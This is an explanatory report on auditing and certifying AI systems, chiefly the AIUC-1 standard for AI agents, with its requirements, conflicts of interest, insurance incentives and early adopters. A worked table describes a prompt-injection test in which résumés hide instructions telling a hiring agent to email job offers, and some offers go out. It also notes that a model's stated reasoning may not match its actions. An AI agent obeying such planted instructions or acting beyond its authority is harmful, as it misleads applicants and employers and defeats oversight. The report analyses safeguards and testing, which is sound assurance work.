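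Under the first part, auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI, whether in its accounting or indirectly through other parts of the business. The hiring vendor might charge employers for each applicant its software screens. If the software counted some applicants twice, the vendor could overstate its revenue, so the financial auditor would care about the count. The auditor would care little about the impact ratio, unless rejected applicants seemed likely to win enough in court to affect the accounts. An audit of the vendor's financial statements is therefore no evidence about bias, even if the auditor studied the software closely.

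The second part covers the risk that AI will distort evidence and auditors' judgement unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism. Firms already use AI to assess risk, prepare data and flag anomalies, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board has also been considering further guidance on AI and data analytics.

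An auditor's tool could miss errors in an AI system if both are built on the same language model. Suppose the vendor's software credits an applicant with a forklift licence that is not on the résumé. When the auditor checks a sample, the tool may make the same mistake and confirm the licence. An auditor who used a different model, or read some of the résumés personally, would be more likely to catch it.

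The international position is similar. *Compliance urged to respond to consultation on modernizing international audit standards* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the IAASB is consulting on revisions to three International Standards on Auditing, which govern audits of financial statements. An accountant who examined the vendor's redrafted claim under international rules would use ISAE 3000, which contains no criteria for AI. ICAEW's guidance on suitable criteria would help the accountant reject the word "fair", but not choose between 0.80 and another threshold.

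The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes an AI auditing framework for its members, who usually work for the organisation they audit. ISACA, which also awards the AAIA credential, publishes a toolkit for auditing AI. The vendor's internal audit team could use either to find problems long before an outside accountant's audit, but an employer deciding whether to buy the software would probably never see the team's report.

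The AICPA is still organising its work on AI. On 2 December 2026, it and the Chartered Institute of Management Accountants (CIMA) announced that Amy Pawlicki would lead their AI alignment and coordination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*). The AICPA is also piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs AIUC-1. The Journal of Accountancy expects the certification to launch fully in early 2027.

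## AIUC-1 and other private schemes modelled on SOC 2

The AICPA's partner in the pilot is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents. AIUC launched in July 2025 with a standard, AIUC-1, that it likened to SOC 2, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes two products, a certificate and an insurance policy, that are meant to give buyers confidence in an agent.

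An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, but, as *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out, the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one. In July 2026, AIUC suggested a definition to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* defines an agent as software that pursues a goal someone else has set and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Software that only scores résumés would barely qualify, so suppose the hiring vendor adds an agent that reads applications, books interviews and emails applicants.

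### What AIUC-1 requires

The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC retired two others earlier in the year by merging them into existing requirements.

| Domain | Active requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another (A005) |
| B. Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent (B002) |
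| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, including biased ones (C003) |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinated outputs (D001) |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change (E004) |
| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks (F002) |
| Total | 51 | |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for third-party testing. Most of the rest concern policies, safeguards and records, which an auditor can examine much as a SOC 2 auditor would. The two requirements on society involve especially little testing, because a vendor can rely largely on test results from the company that developed the underlying model.

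Some requirements apply only to certain kinds of agent. A voice agent has to deal with risks specific to voice, according to ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice software. Other requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), monitoring the agent across categories of risk (C008) and letting users intervene in real time (C009). The hiring vendor could therefore skip human review of its agent's riskiest outputs, though it would still have to detect and respond to the risks it had identified.

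AIUC also sorts the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". Under E015, for instance, the vendor should log the agent's inputs and outputs, but making the logs tamper-evident is only a "may". An auditor might therefore rely on a log that the vendor's staff were able to edit.

### From application to certificate

After the vendor chooses an agent to submit, AIUC looks for gaps in its policies and safeguards and helps close them, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC then runs the technical tests, including simulated attacks. Next, an outside auditor examines the evidence. The auditor writes the final report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate, according to Sensiba. Both Schellman and Sensiba sell these audits.

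Schellman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. That is much shorter than the period a Type 2 SOC 2 report usually covers. The auditor could sample older logs, but a safeguard that the vendor installed last month with AIUC's help would have none.

The certificate lasts 12 months, provided that technical tests take place at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Quarterly tests are an advantage over an ISO certification body's yearly visits, but a vendor that updates its agent every week would still release about 13 versions between tests. AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring the vendor to test significant changes itself and have a named person approve them. One suggested trigger for approval is a 10% change in the agent's performance on the vendor's own evaluations.

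AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks. Two certificates issued six months apart may therefore rest on different requirements, so a buyer should ask which release the auditor used.

A buyer should also ask how closely the certified agent resembles the one being sold. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates do not show that a customer has configured a system properly. If an employer connects the hiring agent to its payroll records, the agent can do damage that the version AIUC tested could not.

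### One requirement from text to result

Under requirement D003, a vendor must prevent its agent from using software tools to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. D004 requires a third party to test this at least every three months. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The table adapts this example to the hiring agent, with invented figures.

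| Stage | What AIUC-1 asks for | What the hiring vendor might show |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools (D003.1) | Restrict the agent to approved tools and check each request | A configuration that lets the agent book interviews and send two standard emails |
| Limits (D003.2) | Cap the rate or value of actions | No more than 50 bookings a day |
| Records (D003.3) | Log the agent's use of tools | An entry for every booking and email |
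| Human approval (D003.4, supplemental) | Have a person confirm sensitive actions | A recruiter approves each rejection |
| Test (D004.1) | Try to make the agent exceed its authority | 200 résumés with hidden instructions to email the applicant a job offer |
| Result | Record the findings, fixes and any retest | Six offers go out; the vendor fixes the fault; one goes out in the retest |

AIUC prefers logs of what an agent did to the agent's own explanation, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. This preference is sensible, since a log showing that the agent sent no offer is much better evidence than a message in which it says it spotted the trick.

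It is less clear whether one wrong offer in 200 is good enough. The published text of D004 calls for qualified testers, regular tests and records of results and fixes, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The notes to a podcast episode, *AIUC-1*, featuring AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman, state that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't", which would require a pass mark. AIUC may apply one in its own tests, and a buyer should ask what it is. In its filing, AIUC recommends that the assessor's report state the acceptance criteria and leaves the buyer to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

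A system with the impact ratio of 0.70 could easily pass this process. AIUC-1 mentions bias, unlike the controls in ISO/IEC 42001, but treats it mainly as a matter of what an agent says. Its example of a benchmark for harmful outputs is ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. An agent that never writes anything offensive could still reject a much larger share of one group than of another. The standard makes monitoring for discriminatory patterns optional (a "may").

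The vendor could change that by listing unequal selection rates in its risk taxonomy. Under C012, a third party would then have to test for them every three months. An employer could make that listing a condition of buying the agent, and would get an outside measurement of bias that neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 guarantees.

### The arrangement with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

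The existing rules suggest how the work for SOC 2 and AIUC-1 might be divided. Only a licensed accountant can sign a SOC 2 report, and AIUC currently runs the technical tests and issues the AIUC-1 certificate. A firm such as Schellman or Sensiba could examine the vendor's controls for both. The certifier BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, but it would need an accounting firm for the SOC 2 part.

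"Combined" could mean a single opinion or two documents delivered together. If it is a single opinion, the licensed accountant would be answerable for the conclusion about the agent as well as the one about security controls. The accountant would also have to decide whether AIUC-1's requirements are suitable criteria and how far to trust tests run by a company with a financial interest in the result. If there are two documents, the accountant might be answerable only for the SOC 2 report. Employers should check who signed each conclusion and which criteria it refers to.

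They should also be careful not to read too much into the AICPA's name. The AICPA does not approve individual SOC 2 reports, and its partnership with AIUC is not evidence that the AICPA has examined any particular agent. The Trust Services Criteria are suitable by definition, but the partnership does not by itself give AIUC-1 that status. The revision of the Trust Services Criteria is a separate project.

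"Comprehensive" is generous for a review that can leave out the impact ratio. Whether the review is independent depends largely on AIUC.

### One company, many jobs

AIUC does several jobs that SOC 2 and accredited ISO certification divide among different organisations.

| Job | SOC 2 | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
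| Approve the auditors | State boards license them | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Help the client prepare | Consultants, toolmakers or accountants | Anyone except the certification body | AIUC |
| Test the AI system | Not usually part of the work | Not usually part of the work | AIUC |
| Examine policies and records | Accounting firm | Certification body | An auditor that AIUC has approved |
| Issue the result | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC |
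| Sell related insurance | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

The security commentator Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, according to Zeltser. AIUC could loosen the standard to attract more customers, approve lenient auditors, or pass a weak agent in order to sell insurance for it. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave overly generous ratings before the financial crisis of 2008.

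AIUC's most troubling combination of roles may be that it helps a vendor fix its weaknesses, then tests the agent and decides whether to certify it. A failed test could therefore mean that AIUC's own advice was poor. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid this overlap. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and does not advise clients. That protects the independence of the document review, but Schellman does not run the technical tests, which are the main reason to choose AIUC-1 over the alternatives.

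Combining these jobs also has a practical advantage. Few settled methods for testing agents exist, so a company that writes the requirements, runs the tests and sees the failures can learn faster than three organisations that exchange reports. AIUC has relevant experience, since Dattani was previously chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tests leading AI models. But if AIUC's tests miss a kind of attack, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it. AIUC acknowledged in its filing that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

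### Does insurance keep AIUC honest?

AIUC tells its critics that it loses money when a certified agent fails. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". This is a better answer than most auditors can give, because an insurer receives a claim for a problem that a SOC 2 auditor could miss and never hear about.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays. Suppose that certifying and insuring a doubtful agent would earn AIUC $40,000 a year before claims, and that the agent's weaknesses add a 5% chance of a $2 million claim. If AIUC pays a share *s* of claims, it gains by turning the agent away only if:

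*s* × 0.05 × $2,000,000 > $40,000

*s* > 0.4

AIUC would lose an average of $60,000 a year by accepting the agent if it paid every claim in full, but would gain $30,000 if it paid only 10% of each claim. According to the podcast notes, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors back policies. Those investors may carry much of the loss. They have their own reasons to watch AIUC and could raise their prices or withdraw if claims were high, but that might take years.

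AIUC has even less at stake if a vendor gets the certificate without buying insurance. An insured vendor's failure also costs AIUC nothing unless someone makes a claim that the policy covers. This is a serious limitation for bias, because few rejected applicants would know that biased software had turned them away, and fewer would sue. An insurer has a strong reason to stop an agent from emailing false job offers, which employers would notice within hours, but a much weaker reason to measure selection rates.

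Very large losses create a different gap. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer's loss is the same whether the agent does $10 million or $500 million of damage.

Claims data could show whether the incentive works. To judge it, outsiders would need at least:

- the share of losses that AIUC itself bears
- the number of agents it has insured, how heavily customers used them, and which held certificates
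- every claim, including those the insurer refused
- test results for each agent, and how many agents AIUC declined to certify or stopped certifying.

Even with all this, a useful comparison would take time. Suppose 4% of uncertified agents cause a serious claim each year and certification halves that to 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of agents needed in each group is about:

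(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

That means 1,140 certified and 1,140 uncertified agents, all insured for a year on similar terms. AIUC might have few uncertified customers, so the uncertified group would probably have to come from other insurers. The comparison would also overstate AIUC-1's benefit if careful companies were more likely to seek certificates.

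AIUC could offer some evidence sooner by checking whether certified agents with more test failures went on to have more claims. If they did, the tests would at least be measuring something relevant. It could also publish how its premiums vary with test results, since an insurer that charges the same premium for every certified agent presumably does not think its tests reveal much about risk.

### STAR for AI and HITRUST

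The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, takes a less concentrated approach. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls for generative AI, with separate auditing instructions for different kinds of organisation. For example, one control requires a company to review its audit policies at least once a year. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells an auditor to check that a provider, such as the hiring vendor, has policies for each of its cloud environments. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, which applies to the employer, tells the auditor to check that procurement policies state what audits suppliers must undergo.

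This division by role is useful because AIUC-1 and SOC 2 contain little guidance on how a buyer should behave. But both examples concern policies, and an auditor could confirm them without running the software. The guidelines also let auditors adapt the procedures using their professional judgement, so two audits may differ in depth.

STAR for AI extends the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security assessments from cloud services to AI. Companies can assess themselves at the lower level, while the higher level builds on ISO/IEC 42001 certification by an outside body. A buyer should therefore check a listing's level before treating the listing as independent evidence.

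HITRUST, best known for certifying information security in American healthcare, offers both an assessment of how an organisation manages AI risk and a security certification for AI systems in use. For the certification, HITRUST writes the criteria, approves the assessors and grants the certificate, as AIUC does, but outside assessors test the controls and HITRUST checks their work before issuing the result. I.S. Partners, a compliance firm, groups HITRUST's AI framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as broader structures for governance and risk management, and describes AIUC-1 as specific to the operational risks of agents. A hospital choosing diagnostic software might reasonably want HITRUST's certification for security, but it would need other evidence that the software's diagnoses were right.

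### Who has adopted AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has attracted some well-known names within about a year of its first audits.

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | AIUC launches publicly |
| 3 February 2026 | Schellman becomes the first authorised auditor |
| 6 May 2026 | Fieldguide, which sells AI software to accounting firms, announces a certificate |
| 27 August 2026 | KPMG announces a certificate for aIQ Capture |
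| 4 November 2026 | Sensiba announces full accreditation as an assessor |
| 18 November 2026 | BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, announces a certificate |

The dates come from the companies' announcements and from Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. The announcements describe each company as the first of its kind to earn the certificate. Fieldguide (2026) was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms, and BlackLine was the first "agentic financial operations platform". Companies can keep finding new categories in which to be first, so these claims are a poor measure of how widely the scheme has spread.

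Adoption so far also leans towards companies close to the audit business. KPMG sells assurance, and Fieldguide, which Schellman audited, sells software to firms that provide it. Some early customers may therefore value AIUC-1 partly because they expect to profit from a market for AI audits, though this does not show that anyone did poor work. Demand from ordinary buyers would be more persuasive, for example if large employers began refusing to use AI hiring agents that lacked a certificate.

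Some certificate holders already overstate what their certification shows. Fieldguide said its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. Eleven weeks later, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.
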